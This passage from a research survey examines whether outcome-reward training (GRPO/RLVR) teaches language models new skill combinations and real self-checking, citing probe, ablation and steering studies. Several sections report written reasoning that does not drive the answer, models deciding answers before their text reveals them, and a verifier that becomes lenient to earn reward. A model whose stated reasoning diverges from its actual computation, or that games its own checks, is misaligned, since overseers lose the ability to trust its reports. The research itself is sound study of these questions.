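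Other models and tasks could need more or less than this 1%. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, so 1% is still about 100 million tokens of very simple problems. The result shows that the model didn't have to see long problems in the new setting before GRPO, as long as it knew the basic operations there and had seen long problems elsewhere.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar requirement using invented biographies. Their questions combined facts the model had to remember with facts supplied in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might name a magazine's new editor, and the model would have to recall the editor's business partner to give the partner's occupation. Supervised fine-tuning on such questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar chains of relationships, but only 18% when a chain included a relationship absent from the training questions.

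The model fine-tuned on memory questions and prompt questions separately at first did worse than the model fine-tuned on combined questions, scoring 35% on familiar chains and 24% on chains with unfamiliar relationships. GRPO on combined questions then improved it greatly, and it clearly outperformed the other model on unfamiliar relationships. GRPO added almost nothing to the model that had started with combined questions. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well either.

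### Was the ability to combine skills already there?

A supporter of the sharpening view might argue that these models could already combine skills but rarely did. This is partly true in the string experiment. The starting model solved many two-function problems when given enough attempts, so GRPO had successes to reward.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the objection with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Qu taught both operations to three small models until they performed each one almost perfectly, and then gave them problems that mixed two to four operations. None of the models solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Qu then applied GRPO to these models, and also to copies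 that had first seen 100 worked examples of mixed operations:

| Model | Single operations only: pass@1 before → after GRPO | With 100 mixed examples: pass@1 before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |

Gemma's training problems explain its improvement, which seemed to come from nothing. Before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each, so its success rate could have been as low as one in about 21,000. The component skills alone were therefore not enough, and GRPO needed at least a few complete solutions. The reward in this experiment also required every intermediate string to be correct, which made the first success harder to get than with a pure outcome reward.

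These results support the sceptics on one point, since GRPO did not create combinations that the model never sampled before training. But it makes little sense to say that Gemma already had an ability it showed perhaps once in 21,000 attempts. As in the chain-following task, making the individual steps more reliable can turn a very rare solution into a routine one.

A model may also be able to write a type of solution but rarely use it on the problems that need it. For *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, or a four-number extension of it, from Countdown training. The base models wrote expressions of this form, but very rarely for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. After GRPO on the remaining puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B could use the missing forms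 correctly. It had already learned to write these expressions in pretraining, and GRPO made it better at matching them to the right puzzles.

Park and colleagues also criticise Yuan and colleagues for treating composition as a chain in which each step uses the result of the one before. In Countdown, a model that writes A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) must commit to the first division before it has worked out the bracket. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 61% of the time when its answer divided one number by an expression with three, compared with 88% when it divided one pair by another. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80% and 91%. A model that learns to extend a chain may therefore still struggle with problems that require planning ahead, although the gap was smaller in the larger model.

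### From small tasks to large models

The best evidence on larger models comes from *Composition-RL* (2026), which joins existing problems with checkable answers into longer ones. Training on two-part problems improved accuracy on three-part problems in four models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The smallest model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after RLVR on the original problems. The largest scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. But the researchers did not control the models' pretraining, and a chain of separate problems needs less planning than a difficult proof.

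In the artificial tasks, researchers chose the basic skills and knew that combining them would solve the problem. With a hard mathematics problem, they don't know in advance which skills are enough. If training fails, the model may lack a skill, may be unable to combine the skills it has, or may not have sampled a success yet. Qu found that even a simple test of basic skills can mislead. Some models that had seen an operation only inside worked combinations could use it there but failed almost every time to perform it alone.

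The training conditions differ too. Sun and colleagues trained on a single family of problems, and success rates rose only after hundreds of steps. In a large mixed training set, each hard family would come up far less often, and updates from other problems could easily outweigh those from its few successes. It is therefore still unknown how much of the improvement in large reasoning models comes from new combinations of existing skills. To measure this, researchers would need to know what was in the pretraining data and compare the model's solutions before and after RLVR on problems it almost never solved at first.

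## When a model writes that it is checking its work, does the check do anything?

Self-checking is a good candidate for a reusable strategy because it could help in almost any subject. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote words such as "wait" and "verify" far more often by the end of its training, but that doesn't show that its checks became more effective. A model could write these words more often without finding more errors, or find an error and fail to correct it.

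### Checking phrases become more frequent

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

To explain the gap, the researchers used another language model to find four behaviors in the solutions. Verification means checking an intermediate result, and backtracking means dropping an approach that has failed. Subgoal setting means breaking the problem into smaller steps, and backward chaining means working back from the target to the given numbers. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training. It then verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama did little of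 either throughout.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions with these behaviors and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with the same behaviors but wrong answers worked just as well. Examples filled with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone don't explain the gain. When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common and the other two less common.

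These results show that a habit of checking can help a model learn from outcome rewards, at least on Countdown. But checking is unusually easy in this game because the model only has to compare a number with the target, which it can't do with a long calculation or a proof.

Qwen's later solutions also show why counting phrases is an unreliable way to measure checking. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one combination after another without comment. A phrase count would record less checking, although the model was still rejecting wrong results.

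GRPO strengthens any phrase that regularly accompanies success, so a model could learn to write "let me verify" more often even if every check only repeats the answer.

### How often do checks change the answer?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 rollouts from each model. They used a language model to find every line that stated a possible final answer, and treated the text between consecutive answers as a reflection. In a sample, human reviewers agreed with 94% of the language model's selections.

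More than 90% of the reflections kept a correct answer or repeated a wrong one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

This method misses checks that come before the first complete answer, such as noticing a wrong sign in the third line. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) covers checks during the reasoning and reports that most of them also found no error and did not change the outcome.

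If a model's first answer is usually right, even a perfect checker will mostly confirm it, so a high rate of confirmation doesn't show that the checks are poor. It is more informative to measure how often a wrong answer is followed by a correct one. In Llama and Qwen models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model, this happened only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. Including more successful corrections in the fine-tuning data did not raise the rate.

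d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a solution. They first searched for cues such as "wait" and "actually", and then had GPT-4o judge whether the model had really switched approach. The data came from Qwen and Llama models at many points during GRPO training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. Of more than a million solutions, about 6.3% contained a shift, and shifts did not become more frequent as training went on.

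For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solutions with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. Most of this gap comes from mixing the three tasks, because about 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing. In mathematics, solutions were correct 14.4% of the time with a shift and 32.7% without, and comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the difference to about 8 percentage points. The remaining difference doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model may be more likely to shift when an attempt is already going wrong.

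The researchers then ran each problem a second time with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. The gain was larger on the 20% of solutions where the model had been least certain of its next tokens. Unprompted shifts did not reliably help on those solutions. The cue raised accuracy by only 0.45 points on crosswords and by almost nothing on Rush Hour.

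In mathematics, the cue repaired about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones, so it did not make the model good at telling them apart. But it did help. About twice as many answers were wrong as right to begin with, so the cue repaired about twice as many as it spoiled, whereas a second attempt without the cue would, on average, repair and spoil equal numbers. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models checked less when their prompts contained a lot of extra text, and that adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of their reasoning improved their answers.

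### Does outcome training improve the checks?

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from better first answers. Some of that gain may reflect better checking before the first answer, which the comparison doesn't measure separately.

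Researchers can measure errors in a model's checks directly in a small artificial setting. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes tiny transformers trained to multiply whole numbers in steps. Supervised fine-tuning taught each model to mark its own steps as right or wrong, and the model retried any step it rejected. The researchers then applied GRPO with an outcome reward.

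After GRPO, the models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they were more lenient rather than better at telling the two apart. Yu, Xia and colleagues explain that each needless rejection uses up part of a rollout's limited length, so leniency can earn more reward. Leniency is also easy to learn, because the model only has to favour the "right" label. Accuracy rose on numbers of the lengths used in training but barely changed on longer ones.

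Other results on this question conflict. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to produce answers didn't improve its ability to judge them, although training it to judge its answers made it better at producing them. In *S²R* (2025), models first learned from examples of verifying and correcting answers. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards then made them better at recognising and correcting their wrong answers, and they changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. Early teaching can't fully explain this improvement, though it may have helped, because the tiny transformers also learned to check before GRPO.

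### Cutting the chain of thought short

Removing part of the written reasoning tests more directly whether it affects the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a chain of thought after each token and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives its eventual answer a high probability near the start, the rest of the text has little effect on that answer.

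Let T be the number of tokens in the chain of thought, and pₖ the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first k tokens. The measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here, JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two yes-or-no probabilities p and q, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

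where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). JS is 0 if the probabilities are equal, and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

For a simplified example, take four cut-off points and two invented models that both end with a 90% probability for their answer:

| Share of reasoning kept | Model A: probability | Model A: JS | Model B: probability | Model B: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.397 | 0.85 | 0.004 |
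| 50% | 0.20 | 0.397 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.091 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.22 | | 0.001 |

Model A needs most of its reasoning to reach the answer, while Model B has nearly settled on its answer after the first quarter.

The researchers also measured whether the reasoning was sufficient, meaning that a reader could get the answer from the text. They removed the stated answer from the chain of thought and gave the rest to a stronger language model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the stronger model gave the same answer both times. The test is lenient because a chain of thought can pass with some steps missing.

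The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 separate tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers, sorting words and solving small Sudokus. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1.

The researchers also trained copies of the model to answer directly, without writing any reasoning. The reasoning model was about 5 points less accurate on average than these copies on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. Where the measures were low, the model had therefore learned the task without needing its written reasoning. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

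The measures rose reliably on the tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, with CIR going from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy went from 11% to 56%. Outcome rewards can therefore produce reasoning that affects the answer, and may do so mainly when the model can't solve the task without reasoning. This fits the proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues, in which a transformer needs intermediate tokens only for problems that take too many steps to solve at once.

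In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. When made to answer general-knowledge questions early, the models often gave their eventual answer long before their text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, their early answers became accurate only gradually. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost entirely in responses where probes also detected a large change in the model's expected answer. These passages therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, although the evidence was inconsistent on whether they coincided with the change.

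### Two ways to make the reasoning matter

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first tried to fix this with a little supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. They chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, and trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. Without this step, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during GRPO, and accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With 64 examples, CIR rose to about 0.4. Accuracy also improved with more examples, reaching roughly 50–63% in the better runs. The examples may have supplied a workable procedure that the model lacked for these tasks.

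The second remedy added CIR or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. This is no longer a pure outcome reward, because it also depends on the reasoning. The similar accuracy suggests that the model could write reasoning that influenced its answer without solving more problems.

Neither measure isolates self-checking. CIR could be high because the first derivation matters, even if none of the later checks has any effect. It can also be low when a check is useful, because confirming an answer barely changes its probability.

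### What confirmation is worth

A check can be worth making even if it usually confirms the answer, because a model can't identify its wrong answers in advance. To test the effect of skipping later checks in Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and stopped the reasoning there. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Some of that 3.8-point loss probably came from stopping at the wrong place, because reflection had added at most 3.5 points in any of the eight models. The rest came from skipping the checks, even though they usually don't change the answer.

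Yu, Xia and colleagues prove that even weak checks can improve accuracy. Suppose each step is right with probability μ. The check wrongly rejects a right step with probability r and wrongly accepts a wrong step with probability a, and the model retries each rejected step until one passes. The probability that an accepted step is right is then

μ(1 − r) / [μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)a]

This is greater than μ whenever r + a is less than 1, which only requires the check to be better than guessing.

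Suppose a model gets 90% of its steps right, and its check rejects 30% of right steps and misses half of the wrong ones. Accepted steps are then right 0.63/(0.63 + 0.05) ≈ 92.6% of the time. On a ten-step problem, this raises the chance of getting every step right from about 35% to 47%, but the model has to write about 14.7 steps on average instead of ten because it rewrites the rejected ones. The check rejects 27 right steps for every 5 wrong ones.

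The proof assumes that retries are unlimited and that attempts are independent of one another. In practice, a model that fails a step once may be more likely to fail it again, and in that case the check must meet a stricter standard.

### Expressing doubt and correcting an error

*Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts a model's uses of the word "wait" by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, "wait" usually introduces a new line of thought. After it, the model is usually double-checking or restating a solution it has already reached.

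Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, distinguish expressing doubt from the correction that may follow. They argue that a model can drift away from the right answer without writing an obvious contradiction, so nothing in its text prompts a correction. Once the model writes that it is unsure, that statement becomes input for its next tokens and can lead it to recheck its reasoning.

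To test this, researchers took failed solutions from two Qwen base models, cut the solutions off at various points and let the models continue. Adding a short expression of doubt, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", led to a correct answer for about 15% of the failed solutions. This worked nearly as well as adding phrases that asked for a check, even though the expression of doubt didn't identify the error. When the researchers cut a solution off 90% of the way through and added nothing, the models almost never reached a correct answer.

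They also examined unprompted corrections in four reasoning models that began with doubt alone, without any visible error. On average, only 24% of these corrections occurred in solutions that had gone wrong, and the rest occurred where the reasoning was sound. Even so, preventing two reasoning models from using nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", lowered accuracy by about 10%, although the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways.

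Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct solutions, which it had written under an instruction not to express doubt. On the 2024 AIME, the score of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 80% to 43%. The fine-tuning itself may have caused some of this drop, since scores also fell for base models that rarely expressed doubt unprompted. The four reasoning models had learned largely by imitating stronger models, so these experiments show how expressing doubt can affect a model that already has the habit, but not whether outcome rewards create that habit.

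Models often identify a problem in their answer without fixing it. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They recorded separately whether a model used reflective wording, identified a conflict between its answer and a clue, found a better interpretation and then kept it. When a model identified a conflict, it made no effective revision afterwards in 33% to 67% of solutions, depending on the model. The models also dropped between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations they found.

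The models' final answers were still more accurate than their first ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. Its correction rate was much higher than that of the small models Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, though the tasks were very different. The method covers only visible reasoning, which averaged about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably missed much of that model's checking.

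Guo and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier reasoning makes correction harder. They selected 60 solutions in which Qwen 3.7 Plus had noticed a conflict but still favoured a wrong answer. When the model continued with its earlier reasoning in view, it kept the wrong answer in 34 cases and found the right one in 6. When it saw only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and the conflict, it kept the wrong answer in 15 cases and found the right one in 11. In a separate set of solutions, removing the earlier reasoning also led the model to abandon some correct answers.

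## What has been found inside networks trained on outcomes?

Cutting a chain of thought short can show whether the written steps affect the answer, but not how the network evaluates a step or selects the next one. Researchers investigate this by studying the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes the text. They try to read information from the activations, modify them, and check whether the base model already computed the same thing.

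### Reading correctness from activations

The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. For example, if the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Real probes often use thousands of activations.

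Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used probes to predict whether a model's intermediate answers were correct. They split long chains of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model find and grade the answer in each piece. The probe received the final-layer activations from the end of each piece. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

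For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC depended on both the training data and the test:

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on mathematics did little better than guessing on the logic puzzles. On the AIME, probes trained on other datasets gave probabilities that differed from the true success rates by an average of 25 to 31 percentage points, compared with 10 for a probe trained on AIME problems.

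Stopping the reasoning once the probe assigned a high enough probability to the answer being correct reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. The models therefore often kept reasoning after their activations indicated a correct answer.

This doesn't show that outcome rewards create the signal. Five of the six models had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and only QwQ-32B had gone through reinforcement learning. The signal was much weaker in an ordinary Llama model than in one fine-tuned on those solutions, but that comparison tests the effect of imitating DeepSeek-R1, not of outcome rewards.

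A probe may also predict wrong answers by recognising hard problems rather than errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B that reached an AUC of 0.95 on new mathematics problems. But using it to choose among 12 attempts at the same problem gave a correct answer only 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. Much of the high AUC probably came from telling easy problems from hard ones. The probe did detect some errors, since it gave wrong attempts a higher average error score than right attempts at the same problem.

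### Testing whether the network uses the information

Even a perfectly accurate probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Suppose one activation equals 1 exactly when an answer is right, but every later layer multiplies it by zero. A probe on that activation would be right every time, yet removing the activation wouldn't change the network's output.

To test whether a network uses something found inside it, researchers change the network and observe what it does. They can disable a component by setting its output to zero, copy in activations from another run, or steer the network by adding a vector to its activations. Disabling almost any large part of a network does some damage, so a good test also disables other parts of the same size for comparison.

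Yuan, Su and colleagues tried several ways of changing activations based on their probe. Subtracting the direction associated with errors changed overall accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Averaging the activations with those from a correct solution reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a small set of problems from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors but doesn't cause them.

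That conclusion is too strong. The blended activations made the output incoherent, so the test couldn't show what the error signal does. On the same kind of problem, subtracting the error direction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but there were so few problems that the gain could be due to chance. The experiments show that the signal is hard to exploit, but the network may still use it.

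### How a model checks a Countdown answer

The most detailed study of self-checking after outcome training is *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), in which Lee, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's method.

They chose Countdown because the target number is in the prompt, so they knew which part of the text the model would have to use to check an answer. Training also made the model's solutions very uniform. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it tried one combination after another and labelled each failure "not 28". When it reached 40 × 14 / 20, it wrote "this works". The researchers could therefore examine the network just before each verdict.

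They first checked which words the activations at that point made most likely. In the last few layers, these were words such as "success" and "yes" for correct attempts, and "not" and Chinese words for "does not conform" for wrong ones. Linear probes could distinguish correct from wrong attempts with more than 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding a probe's weights to the activations could make the model label a wrong attempt as correct, or a correct one as wrong.

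The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that produced this difference. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, and feed-forward units, which add fixed vectors to the activations. Some of these vectors matched the probe's direction and made words such as "correct" or "failed" more likely. Switching off the vectors associated with success made the model's prediction less certain, but "this" remained the most likely next word.

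The attention heads mattered more. When the model had just produced a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues call them previous-token heads because they attend to an earlier occurrence of the current number. In 300 cases where the model had found and recognised a solution, the researchers disabled these heads whenever it was about to judge a result. In nearly every case, the model then rejected its correct solution and kept searching.

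Disabling just three heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. To find them, the researchers calculated how strongly each of the 33 heads would activate the success vectors, then disabled the highest-scoring heads one at a time. With these three disabled, most of the success vectors became nearly inactive. This suggests that the heads compare the result with the target, the success vectors respond to a match, and the model then writes "this works". Disabling different small sets of heads, found with other scoring methods, also stopped the checking, so these three are only part of the mechanism.

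This check determines whether the model stops or keeps searching, so it has a real effect, unlike many of the reflections that Kang and colleagues counted.

Lee and colleagues also tested the base model, using five examples in the prompt to show it the format. Disabling the same 33 heads also made this model reject correct solutions in nearly every case, although it sometimes corrected itself afterwards. Disabling only the three heads had less effect than in the trained model. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

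On this evidence, training mostly elicited the check rather than creating it. The base model could already compare a result with a target, and training made it do so after every attempt without examples in the prompt. But disabling the 33 heads may only have cut off access to the target, which any method of checking would need. The weaker effect of the three heads is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had selected them for their effect in the trained model. Many reasoning problems have no target in the prompt, so checking their answers may require different components.

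### Steering a base model

If training mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, then getting the base model to use those methods at the right moments should make it perform more like the trained one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on nine pairs of base and trained models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

The researchers first grouped the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, based on the activations the sentences produced. For each category, they found a vector that pushed the base model towards that kind of reasoning. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text and the trained model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add to the base model.

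The measure was the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closed:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

On MATH-500, for example, the largest pair trained by reinforcement learning gives (81.8 − 61.1)/(95.8 − 61.1), or about 60%.

| Training method and size | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
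| Reinforcement learning, 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for the four trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In the first group, the hybrids applied the vectors to only about 5–12% of tokens. In tests on two pairs, choosing the category at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

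Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, whereas imitating a stronger model also teaches new ones. This fits the sharpening view, but the 76% figure needs careful interpretation. In the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered only about half of the gap on the two harder benchmarks. The rest of the gap could come from new methods, better execution, or limits of the steering.

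The hybrid also depends on the trained model throughout to identify the disagreements and select the vectors. The vectors came from training the base model to predict the trained model's next tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can do much of the reasoning with detailed guidance, but not that it could find the right moments by itself.

Part of the gap may be unrelated to reasoning. On the school math problems in GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model probably lost points for how it presented or ended its answers, and steering could recover those points without improving its mathematics.

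### Following a model through training

Several studies from 2026 compare activations at different stages of RLVR. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* tracks a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model over 13 checkpoints. The researchers planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect the effect at a later step. For the add-3 error, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across checkpoints, with no clear trend. Another probe distinguished early from late checkpoints at the final answer with an AUC of 0.93, but did little better than chance at the intermediate steps.

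Training had therefore changed how the model represented its answer more than how it represented errors. But accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over this period, so there was little improvement to explain. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR, so the probes would also have missed any earlier change.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, arguing that RLVR built new reasoning behaviors. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features that often correspond to recognizable kinds of text. They found 13 features that were almost inactive at the start of training and became active later.

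The features they describe are weak evidence for this. One responds to the phrase that introduces the final answer and another to "we can write". If a model rarely wrote "we can write" before training, that feature would be inactive even if the model could already set up equations. The researchers also trained the autoencoder on the last checkpoint, so it may describe that checkpoint better than the earlier ones.

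Changing the features provides a stronger test. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of the same base models trained on the same mathematics data, some by reinforcement learning and some by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning kept most of the base model's features, while fine-tuning added many new ones. The paper then looks at questions from other subjects that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and identifies features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model. For Qwen3-4B, 50 features met this condition in all five test sets.

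Setting these features to zero made the trained model fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test set. Strengthening them in the base model made it answer 21% to 38% correctly. The researchers take this as evidence that the base model already had the necessary knowledge.

The selection of questions makes the effects look larger than they are. The base model had failed every question and the trained model had answered every one correctly, so changing their answers could only raise the base model's score and lower the trained model's. Even random guessing would be right 20% to 25% of the time on questions with four or five options. The effects also appeared on two test sets that the researchers hadn't used to find the features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

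Attention heads show a similar contrast between training methods. In *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), supervised fine-tuning activated many additional heads that stayed active, while GRPO activated a few at a time, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Halving the output of one group of the GRPO-activated heads in the base model lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 13.3% to 3.3%, a difference of three problems, but raised it on MATH from 56% to 63%. These heads affect the model's answers, but they don't seem to help on every problem.

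The changes during RLVR can also be gradual. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the probability that successive checkpoints assigned to each word in a fixed set of solutions written by the base model. The probabilities of "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while that of "alternatively" fell. Because every checkpoint was scored on the same text, longer rollouts can't explain the increases, as they might in DeepSeek's word counts.

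### Plans inside Sokoban agents

In all of these language models, the methods that researchers find after reinforcement learning could have come from pretraining. Agents that learn the puzzle game Sokoban from scratch have no pretraining. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps.

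Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained on 250 million moves, with no human text, example solutions or built-in simulator of the game. Its network updates its internal state three times before each move and stores 32 activations per layer for every square of the grid.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. They did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, and their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows.

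The routes changed in ways that resemble a search. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent dropped some routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as expected if the extra time improved the plan.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In levels where the choice was between routes for a box, the change worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random vectors of similar size worked in about 28% to 34% of the agent-route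 levels and 4% to 32% of the box-route levels.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another agent of the same type. They found the plan in particular channels, which are grids of activations with one number for each square. A high value for a square in a "right" channel, for example, means the agent will push a box right when the box reaches that square.

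They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the plan channels reduced the share by 41.3%.

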